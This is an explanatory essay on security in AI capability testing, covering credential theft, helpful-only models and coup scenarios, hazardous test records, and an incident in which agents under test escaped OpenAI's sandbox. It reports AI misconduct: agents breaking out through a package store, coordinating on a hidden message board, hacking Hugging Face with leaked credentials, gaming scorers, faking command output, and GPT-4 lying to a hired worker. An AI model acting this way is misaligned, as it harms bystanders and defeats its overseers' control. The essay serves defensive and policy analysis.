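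Intruders were inside Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of up to 700 Salesloft customers, a figure from CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*. They then searched the data for more passwords and keys. In Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they think the main purpose was to collect credentials.

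On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but gave no sign that anyone had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google published its warning on 26 August and widened it two days later, after finding that the intruders had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The intruders had deleted records of their searches, but the system's logs survived, so Google could publish the network addresses and software names the intruders had used for other customers to look for.

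An evaluator's access to a model often depends on a similar key, stored in the program that sends the test questions. Anyone who copies the key can send their own questions without the evaluator's password. A second login step won't stop them either, because the program doesn't log in.

### Access that stays open

Accounts and keys keep working after an evaluation ends until they are turned off. A tester who has changed jobs may still have access, or a key may remain in an old script on a shared server. Anyone with this leftover access gets the same unguarded model as during the test, and with no deadline they can collect answers slowly enough to avoid attention. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as medium for people who can only send questions and high for those who can change the model's weights.

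Misuse of this kind should be the easiest to notice. The account has no legitimate use after the closing date, so the developer can treat any later request from it as suspicious. This only works if someone has recorded the date and still monitors the account. It works less well when evaluators keep one account for several tests in a row.

There are few documented examples of accounts that stayed active after they were no longer needed. Hurel and colleagues cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of instructions open to anyone, but that was an exposed document, not an account. The Salesloft tokens are a closer example. If the intruders had them by the end of June, as McDermott's description implies, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later.

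### More accounts, more risk

Suppose that each account on a test has a 0.5% chance of being compromised before the test ends. The figure is invented. One account then has a 0.995 chance of staying safe. If the accounts are independent, meaning that a breach of one makes a breach of another no more or less likely, the chance that all *n* of them stay safe is 0.995^*n*. The chance of at least one compromise is

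1 − 0.995^*n*

For 40 accounts this is about 18%, and for 10 accounts about 5%.

Real accounts are not compromised independently. An evaluator's staff may all log in through the same system, use the same laptop software and receive the same fraudulent email. If there is also a 2% chance (another invented figure) that an intruder breaks into the shared login system and gets every account at once, the chance that at least one of *n* accounts is compromised becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.995^*n*.

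| Accounts | Independent risks only | With a 2% shared risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 40 | 18.2% | 19.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Reducing the number of accounts from 40 to 10 still removes most of the risk, but the risk cannot fall below 2% while the shared system remains. Treating the accounts as independent can also overstate the risk. If the original 0.5% came entirely from a shared weakness, either all 40 accounts would be compromised or none would, and the chance of a breach would be 0.5% regardless of the number of accounts. Some accounts are also less secure than others, and an attacker will look for the weakest, so removing one careless tester may reduce the risk more than removing ten careful ones.

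The scenario in the bottom row of the table is more plausible than it looks. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He considered a leak nearly inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have gained access to the model, but the only evidence he offered was the forum's success.

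### Matching controls to the person

The usual controls come from ordinary computer security, and each leaves gaps that another has to cover.

| Control | Dishonest employee | Dishonest evaluator | Intruder with stolen credentials | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat | No effect | Little effect |
| Least privilege | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
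| Hardware keys | No effect | No effect | Stop most password theft, but not token theft | Help only if the person has returned the key |
| Automatic expiry | Little effect on permanent staff | Ends access with the test | Shortens the intrusion | Closes the account |
| Session logs | Show misuse if someone reads them | Show departures from the test plan | Show unfamiliar devices and places | Show any use at all |
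| Two-person approval | Stops someone acting alone | Stops someone acting alone | Helps if the approver contacts the account's owner | Prevents quiet extensions |

Vetting means checking things such as people's identity, past employment and conflicts of interest before they get access. Government institutes can use security clearances, while private evaluators have to arrange their own checks. Ding's case suggests that both should repeat the checks and ask staff to report outside job offers and businesses. Even then, vetting can only find people who already look suspicious.

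Least privilege means giving each person only the access that their task requires. A tester who asks multiple-choice questions about virology doesn't need a version of the model that can run programs, and one who studies hacking doesn't need the biology filters turned off. Least privilege is the only control in the table that limits the damage in all four columns, because it doesn't depend on knowing who is using the account. It can hinder the evaluation, since a tester who follows an unexpected result may need access that nobody foresaw.

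A hardware key is a small device that proves its presence during a login by signing a message from the website. An intruder who has only the password can't produce the signature, and a fake login page can't reuse it because it is tied to the real site's address. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware keys for evaluators, but these would not have stopped the Salesloft intruders, who used stolen tokens. To limit token theft, Larsen and colleagues advise replacing tokens and access keys after a breach and limiting how long a session can last. An access key for a two-week test could expire every day, so a stolen copy would soon stop working.

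Automatic expiry ends access on a set date unless someone renews it. Hurel and colleagues combine it with a checklist for departing testers and a regular search for dormant accounts. Expiry takes little effort, and its main drawback is that it can interrupt a test that overruns. Someone then has to renew the access, which is a good time to check who still needs it.

Session logs record who used the model, when, from where, and for what, but they don't prevent misuse by themselves. The Salesloft intruders tried to hide evidence of their activity, which shows why people shouldn't be able to edit the logs of their own sessions.

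Two-person approval requires a second person to agree before something happens. Anthropic already requires it for access to its model weights. In a test, a second person can approve the list of accounts, the model version, the dates and any later widening of access, though nobody could approve every question when there are thousands. The rule fails if the two people conspire, if the second approves everything without looking, or if the second works for the first and can't safely refuse.

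### A few insiders with an unguarded model

The people who run the company are the hardest to control because they can change the rules or grant themselves exceptions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that senior figures in an AI company or a government could seize power by using exclusive access to AI that surpasses people at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuasion and computer attacks. Forethought's newsletter version, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, gives the example of a chief executive who uses AI to build hidden loyalties into other AI systems.

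*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario that begins with one executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model. Traditional coups need many conspirators, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems can do the conspirators' work, a small group can stage a coup without them. A model with its refusal training intact might still decline to help, as a soldier or an official might, but a helpful-only model is trained not to refuse.

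These arguments rest on hypothetical scenarios. Each would require that the AI could replace a large number of people, that the group had a lead over everyone else, and that nobody inside or outside the company could intervene in time. Only Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks, which was a real but short period of exclusive access. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* separates the danger of what such a model can do from the question of who decides which people and institutions may use it, which better tests of the model can't answer.

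Davidson and colleagues want companies to adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several independent parties. Sharing makes it harder for one group to monopolise a model, but it conflicts with the usual advice to keep the number of accounts small, because each added account gives a thief another way to reach the model. A company could reduce this conflict by giving outsiders the version with safeguards and letting an independent body see the logs of everyone, including executives, who uses the helpful-only version.

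### Proposals to stop keeping helpful-only models

Some people who worry about such coups have proposed that developers stop keeping helpful-only models. They reason that if a model's refusal to serve a bad purpose is an important defence, a company shouldn't have a copy that lacks it. In the stricter version, the developer trains the model to resist misuse from an early stage, so that no fully trained helpful-only model ever exists. In the milder version, the developer trains a helpful-only copy only when a particular test needs one, and deletes its weights afterwards.

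The strict version would make dangerous capabilities much harder to measure, because testers would have only model versions that refuse the most dangerous tasks. The company would then know less about how much damage a thief or a successful jailbreak could do.

Training a model to resist misuse by anyone, including its own developer, means giving it firm values and some willingness to act on them. If those values turn out to be wrong, the model may also resist correction, so critics of this training prefer models that people can adjust. Defenders reply that developers already train models to refuse to help build bombs, and that refusing to help with a coup extends the same training. This reply is convincing for explicit requests, but weaker when a model has to judge from a long series of innocent-looking tasks whether its user is plotting something.

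Making a separate copy of the model for each test avoids most of these problems and reduces exposure. Ten accounts open for 14 days amount to 140 account-days, about a hundredth of the 14,600 from 40 accounts open for a year. A forgotten login is also harmless if the copy it gave access to no longer exists.

This approach has drawbacks. Each copy takes time to train and check, and outside testers sometimes have only a few days. A hurried copy may still refuse some tasks or may have lost some of the original's ability, so its scores could be misleading. Once the copy is deleted, nobody can repeat the test on it, which matters if the developer and the evaluator disagree about the result or if a later incident raises new questions. The developer could keep the training data and settings to make the copy again, but an insider could then use them to do the same.

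The main limit of deletion is that some insiders can make a new copy. An employee who can run training jobs on the company's models can train away the refusals without waiting for a test. Deletion therefore protects best against dishonest evaluators, intruders and the misuse of forgotten accounts. To protect against its own researchers and executives, the developer also has to require a second person to approve any training run that removes refusals, and keep a log that neither person can edit.

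## Hazardous test questions, transcripts and findings

Deleting a helpful-only model leaves the test questions, its answers and the experts' comments on several organisations' computers. Some of this material would help an attacker who never had access to the model. Hurel and colleagues count evaluation data as a separate type of access and list accidental exposure among their seven categories of security risk.

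### From first draft to deletion

Specialists who write biology or hacking tests tend to focus on the steps where untrained people fail, because easy questions wouldn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. The finished set of questions can therefore show an attacker which problems to solve first. For longer tasks, the specialists also write a marking guide that lists what a good answer must contain, which can come close to a checklist for doing the task.

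Arrangements differ between tests, but the records usually spread in this way:

| Record | Why it is hazardous | Who sees it | Where copies end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | They point to the difficult steps | Authors, reviewers and often the developer | Evaluator's storage, developer's request logs |
| Answer key and marking guide | They supply checked solutions | Authors and graders | Evaluator's storage |
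| Transcripts | They may contain complete, working help | Graders, and the developer if it keeps logs | Evaluator's storage, developer's logs, any AI service used for grading |
| Graders' notes | They correct the model's mistakes | Graders and report writers | Spreadsheets, laptops, email |
| Working jailbreaks | They get past a released model's refusals | Testers and the developer's safeguards staff | Messages, lists of faults to fix |
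| Report | It describes what the model can do and where its safeguards fail | The developer, sometimes governments, and the public in a shorter version | Document systems, websites |

Graders' notes are easy to overlook, but a transcript of a model's failed attempt may be fairly harmless until an expert adds what went wrong and how to fix it. Unlike the other records, a jailbreak can stop working once the developer fixes the weakness it exploits, though it may still work on another company's model. Dangerous laboratory instructions stay dangerous for much longer.

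Suppose one transcript contains such instructions. The developer's server logs it, and the evaluator's server saves it. A grader downloads it to a laptop and pastes it into another company's AI model for a second opinion, and an overnight backup makes another copy. Five copies now exist in three organisations, and deleting the evaluator's main file leaves four. Zero data retention would remove only the developer's copy.

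Hurel and colleagues recommend data minimisation, collecting and keeping only what the work requires. An evaluator could keep only the score and a short description of most runs, store the full text of the rest in encrypted form, and set a date for deleting it. But if someone later finds a mistake in the marking guide, nobody can regrade the deleted transcripts. It makes sense to keep the full text until the developer has had time to dispute the results, and to delete copies on laptops and copies made for grading much sooner.

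### Volunteers who use an unguarded model

In a human uplift study, researchers give a model to some volunteers but not to others and compare how well the two groups do on a dangerous task or a close substitute. If the model has no safeguards, volunteers may learn dangerous information from it, and they will keep that knowledge even if the organisers delete the transcripts.

Organisers can vet volunteers, ask why they want to take part, and turn away anyone who worries them. This makes the study safer but less realistic, because the misusers of most concern are often beginners with harmful intentions. Screening should exclude people with such intentions, and a preference for trusted professionals would also exclude beginners.

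Organisers can limit what volunteers take away by having them work on supervised computers, and by collecting their notes and closing their accounts at the end of each session. They can also divide the task so that no volunteer works on every stage. When volunteers write protocols, as in Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview, the study creates another hazardous record, because experts read the protocols and identify the best ones.

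In an early 2024 study, OpenAI restricted who could use a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course, then randomly assigned people within each group to use the internet alone or with GPT-4. Only biologists received the research version. This kept the riskier model from the students, who had the most to learn, but it also meant that the study couldn't measure how much that model would help them.

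In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners practical laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from genetic material. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could have missed a modest effect. It also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much current ones help.

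### Testing without exposing the answers

A proxy task tests a similar skill on a harmless subject. For example, evaluators can ask a model to plan work on a virus that infects only bacteria, or to attack a program they wrote for the test. They can then share the transcripts more freely. Bowen and colleagues' bland chemistry questions were proxies. But evaluators can learn how well success on a proxy predicts success on the real task only by running some dangerous tasks too. They could do this once, on a small set under strict control, and rely on the proxy until a new model seems likely to change the relationship.

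Evaluators can also redact a question set by publishing its format, a few harmless samples and the scores, and keeping the rest private. This also keeps the private questions out of the training data of later models, which could otherwise score well by memorizing them. However, outsiders can't run a redacted test or spot errors in its answer key.

Bricman's *Hashmarks* (2023) proposes publishing each question with a cryptographic hash of its correct answer instead of the answer itself. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters, called a hash. Anyone can calculate the hash of a given text, but recovering the text from its hash should be impractical. A tester hashes the model's answer and checks whether the result matches the published hash.

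In a toy version of this method, the question is "Which planet do people call the red planet?" and the answer must be one word in capitals. Each letter has a number, from A = 1 to Z = 26. The calculation starts from zero and, for each letter of the answer in turn, multiplies the running total by 7, adds the letter's number, and keeps only the last three digits.

| Letter | Calculation | Digits kept |
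|---|---|---|
| M | 0 × 7 + 13 = 13 | 13 |
| A | 13 × 7 + 1 = 92 | 92 |
| R | 92 × 7 + 18 = 662 | 662 |
| S | 662 × 7 + 19 = 4,653 | 653 |

The question-setter publishes 653, the fingerprint of the correct answer, MARS. A model that answers MARS passes, and one that answers VENUS fails because the fingerprint of VENUS is 389. THE PLANET MARS is also correct, but it fails because even the smallest change in wording changes the fingerprint. The method therefore suits short answers with a fixed format. It can't mark a ten-page plan, which is the kind of answer that matters most in many dangerous-capability tests.

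Many words share a fingerprint under the toy hash because it has only 1,000 possible results. A real hash function has enough possible results that accidental matches are extremely rare. But even a perfect hash can't protect an answer that people can guess. An attacker could hash the names of all eight planets and see which one gives 653. A virology question with ten statements, each true or false, has at most 1,024 possible answers. If the hash function is deliberately slowed to one second per guess, trying them all takes about 17 minutes. A million candidates would take one computer more than 11 days, but a thousand computers could finish in about 17 minutes.

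Systems that store passwords face the same problem. They usually use a slow hash and mix in text specific to each entry, so that attackers can't reuse one table of fingerprints across all questions. AI models make the slow hash less effective because they are good at producing a short list of likely answers. An attacker can then use the published fingerprint to find out which answer on the list is right, which might otherwise have required an experiment.

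Another objection is that hashing protects only the answers, and the questions can reveal too much. A reader who sees a question about why a particular step fails learns that the step matters and that a solution exists. If the question-setter hid 20 sensitive questions among 980 ordinary ones, a question picked at random would have a 2% chance of being sensitive, but an expert wouldn't pick at random and could ask a capable model to sort them. Some questions would be unsafe to publish with any number of decoys.

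For those questions, a trusted third party could act as an escrow service. The evaluator would send it the questions, the developer would send it the model, and it would run the test, report the score and prove that it had deleted both. Neither side would see the other's secrets, but a very large model would have to be moved onto unfamiliar computers, and the escrow service would become an attractive target for attackers. An inspector could instead run the test and supervise the deletion inside the developer's data centre. In both versions, the public could not verify the score.

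### Reading OpenAI's transcripts

Redacting test records protects the public and the developer's secrets, but it prevents readers from checking the conclusions. A compromise is to let a few outsiders read the full records and publish what they can. OpenAI tried this in 2026, after AI agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

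Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the models' raw reasoning. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

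OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they cooperated or hid their actions, and whether the test itself contributed to what happened. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and the investigators couldn't question it.

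METR was free to describe the scope and terms in outline, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording that would show readers where information had been removed. METR also stated at the top of its report that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning. METR's private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.

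To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI imposed the limit on excerpts and removed details of how the unreleased model was trained and used. Those redactions did not protect the public from dangerous instructions. Readers can't easily judge whether a company has redacted too much, because they would need to see the missing text. An independent reviewer who could see it could at least judge separately which redactions public safety requires and which protect commercial secrets.

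Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, objected that the company that built the models had chosen the investigators and decided what they could see. They also thought three people and six days were too few for so much material. The history of the inquiry supports this second objection. It was originally planned to last two days, and in those days the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search only on their third visit. Greenblatt later wrote that their understanding of the events had "shifted greatly" during that visit.

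The investigators also had to rely on AI to read most of the records. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity filters hindered the work until OpenAI turned them off. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that Sol had lied. The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. In more than 7% of them, agents had faked the output of at least one command, though METR found only small and obvious trials of the technique.

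METR responded to criticism of its access by saying that OpenAI had cooperated well. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, supplied more data when they pointed out gaps, raised their usage limits tenfold and let them speak at length with nine researchers. METR called this a strong precedent. It stood by its conclusions, but admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Jackson and Ford credited OpenAI for bringing in outsiders and accepted that it could have had legitimate reasons for the limits. Cotra agreed with them that outside scrutiny shouldn't depend on companies volunteering for it.

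The inquiry is much better evidence of what the agents did than of how well OpenAI responded, because its terms excluded that question. The inquiry also revealed more than a redacted document alone could have, since several of METR's corrections came from comparing datasets and asking OpenAI's staff how they had assembled them.

### Cryptographic weaknesses found during testing

Sometimes the dangerous record is a discovery the model made during the test. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update to the existing algorithms may not remove them. They don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics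 and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they told US CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government networks. It adds that Google had also told them about progress in this area, to a lesser extent. The NSA then briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technical officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

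The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to keep both their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks. They also said they would move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

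Users can act on this warning without knowing the details, because the recommended remedy is to adopt the new standards. But they can't judge which systems to replace first or whether the risk justifies hurrying. The announcement also gives rival researchers some help, because they now know that there is something to find in algorithms already in use and that AI models found it.

Anthropic had been more open about other findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company released four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. One described a theoretical attack using a quantum computer, and the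 other three supported the security of these systems, according to Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. False claims that AI had broken RSA, a widely used encryption method, had already circulated on social media. Staying silent while the companies and the government decide what to release is also harmful, because it lets rumours spread.

Outsiders can check some attacks more easily than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in his blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could run the HAWK attack code on a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover secret keys in a few hours. The AES result only makes an attack faster, so experts have to examine the argument. Even a computer-checked proof needs someone to confirm that it proves the right statement.

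A company with a complete attack could prove it without revealing the method by forging a signature for a new key that outsiders created. This wouldn't work if the attack needs too much computing power to carry out. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the public can't test the December findings this way and has to rely on the companies and the two governments.

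The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) consists of 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break. After the lattice papers appeared, it urged AI companies to share which attacks they had tried, which systems had withstood them, and how much computing power and research effort they had spent on each, according to *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报. Such results would help people decide which systems to trust. They could also reveal more than the companies intended, because readers could infer from a complete list of the systems that withstood attack which ones had not.

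There is a separate dispute over whether the companies should continue this work. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause it, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. According to VandeHei, it is unclear whether all of the companies paused. The joint statement did not announce a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that they need to know what a model can do before releasing it, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

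They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Her argument is strong if rivals can make the same discoveries independently, as two companies did here within months. It is weaker against the risk of theft, because stealing the method could be faster than discovering it independently. Because of that risk, the records need better protection whether or not the research continues.

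The government also has mixed interests, because an agency that breaks foreign codes may want to keep a weakness secret for longer than the people who depend on the affected system would. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Clearances would reduce the number of people who could leak a method, but they could exclude some of those best able to check it. The CIRG's members include researchers at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France.

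## When a model under test reaches real systems

Test records can cause harm long after a test. A model can also cause harm during the test if its actions reach systems outside the sandbox. This can happen when the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task on its own with software tools.

ARC Evals, which later became METR, met a mild form of this problem in 2023, when it tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an Asterisk interview about the tests, the interviewer recalls how GPT-4 used TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a visual impairment. ARC Evals acknowledged in *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, which describes the body it set up to hold itself accountable, that its experiments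 could cause harm without proper supervision.

*Improving the safety of AI evals* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) warned that testers were neglecting the risk that a staged escape could become a real one. A company that hires people to attack its computers can trust them not to exploit what they find, but testers who prompt a model to escape can't assume the same of the model. The paper advised testers to examine a model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, before examining its abilities. Mckernon and Shovelain didn't think the models of 2023 could cause a catastrophe. Defenders of the GPT-4 tests thought developers ran a much larger risk by underestimating a model than by having an accident while testing it.

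That was a reasonable judgement about GPT-4, but by 2026 agents could break into well-defended companies, and several did so during tests. They were trying to pass the tests, not to get free as in the staged escapes that Mckernon and Shovelain had worried about.

### ExploitGym and its sandbox

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a specified weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

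OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without much of the protection that its customers' versions have. It described the gaps in a technical report on 26 August and in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The tests lacked, or had less of, the following:

- refusals of hacking requests, which OpenAI had reduced;
- classifiers, the filters on hacking requests and answers;
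- the standing instructions that tell the model in a product to stay within bounds;
- auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen;
- chain-of-thought monitoring, which scans a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

OpenAI already monitored the reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

It relied on the sandbox instead. Each agent worked in its own computing environment, with no direct internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a store of software packages made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted its own copy, which fetched packages from the internet when an agent asked for them, and many agents used the same login. Flaws in that one service could therefore let agents reach both the internet and each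 other.

### Warnings in May, June and July

According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in training on 8 May, when an agent couldn't open the online files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the Artifactory store. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in Artifactory.

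OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this on three occasions before the intrusion.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
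| 5 July | Heavy agent traffic had put Artifactory out of service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the known flaw and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

The responders in June had identified the message board a week before the July outage, so OpenAI had the information but didn't get it to the people who needed it. The July repair was also too narrow, because OpenAI closed the route the agents had used but left them sharing a service connected to the internet. The agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

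### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 8 July agents regained internet access and built a new message board. Two days later one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed on the public web and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents used credentials like these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get deeper into the company's systems. They went from running commands on one server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

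In all, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained internal passwords and some private data, part of which they copied to public pages. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never became part of the product. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first announcement that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Agents also attacked OpenAI, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of its research computers. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

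Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the source. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI received its own security alert on 19 July, about the attack on its research computers. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

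### Why the agents left their tasks

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 that used the message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had first said they were trying to get the test's solutions. Many agents had already worked out their flags by a shortcut but expected the scorer to reject answers not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

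Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as solved ones:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Time could explain part of this difference. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't keeps working and has longer to find the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board the more reasoning they did, and it had given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. Tasks without a solution are still a risk, because they keep an agent working to the end of its budget.

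Removing all 198 tasks would make the test safer but less useful, because some may be solvable, and solving them would show that a model had improved. OpenAI could check by hand which ones are impossible, or let an agent end a run by reporting that its task seems broken. It is now rewarding its models in training for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The shared store made matters worse because an agent that had failed alone could pick up another's discovery, and one agent could talk another out of its doubts. One agent paused after recognising that running commands on Hugging Face's servers would be unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical in their written reasoning and took no part.

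Training had also prepared the models for this behaviour. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating, for example by breaking into the part of the system that held the answer. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the attack. That model had also trained while the first message board existed.

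The incident was exceptional in scale, but the behaviour was less rare than OpenAI suggests when it calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Other OpenAI agents doing unrelated work had used exposed credentials to create pages on Hugging Face's site on 26 May. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) traced agents' misuse of a web security service back to at least 6 March. They linked some of it to OpenAI and found three attempts to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. In a second investigation, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, they found two crude attempts that failed, and no access to private information.

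### Testing with more of the safeguards on

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and supporting software from its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The experiments were preliminary, and the average reduction may be smaller.

A test of maximum ability couldn't include every safeguard that protects a product. OpenAI's classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym answers as unsafe, so a model behind them might score close to zero regardless of its ability. The test could include instructions to stay within bounds, because an agent can follow them and still attack the program it was assigned. But they might also make the agent less willing to attack that program, and a thief running a stolen copy would leave them out. OpenAI reported the fall in compromises but not what happened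 to the scores.

OpenAI could check whether the instructions lower scores by running the 700 tasks that its models have solved, once with the instructions and once without. If the scores match, the instructions can stay. If the instructions lower scores, OpenAI could keep them for most runs and remove them only for a small sample, in a stricter sandbox. A monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning and actions doesn't reduce its ability, so OpenAI didn't need to leave it out to measure the agent's maximum performance.

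ExploitGym was designed to measure whether a model can exploit a particular weakness, not whether it can break into bystanders' systems. A test that forbids attacks on bystanders could underestimate how dangerous a model is, but researchers can measure those attacks safely by building imitation companies inside the sandbox.

Even a hundredfold reduction would not be enough by itself to contain the agents. It would still leave seven of the 700 that joined the attack, and it took only one to find and share the Hugging Face credentials.

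### Other tests that reached real systems

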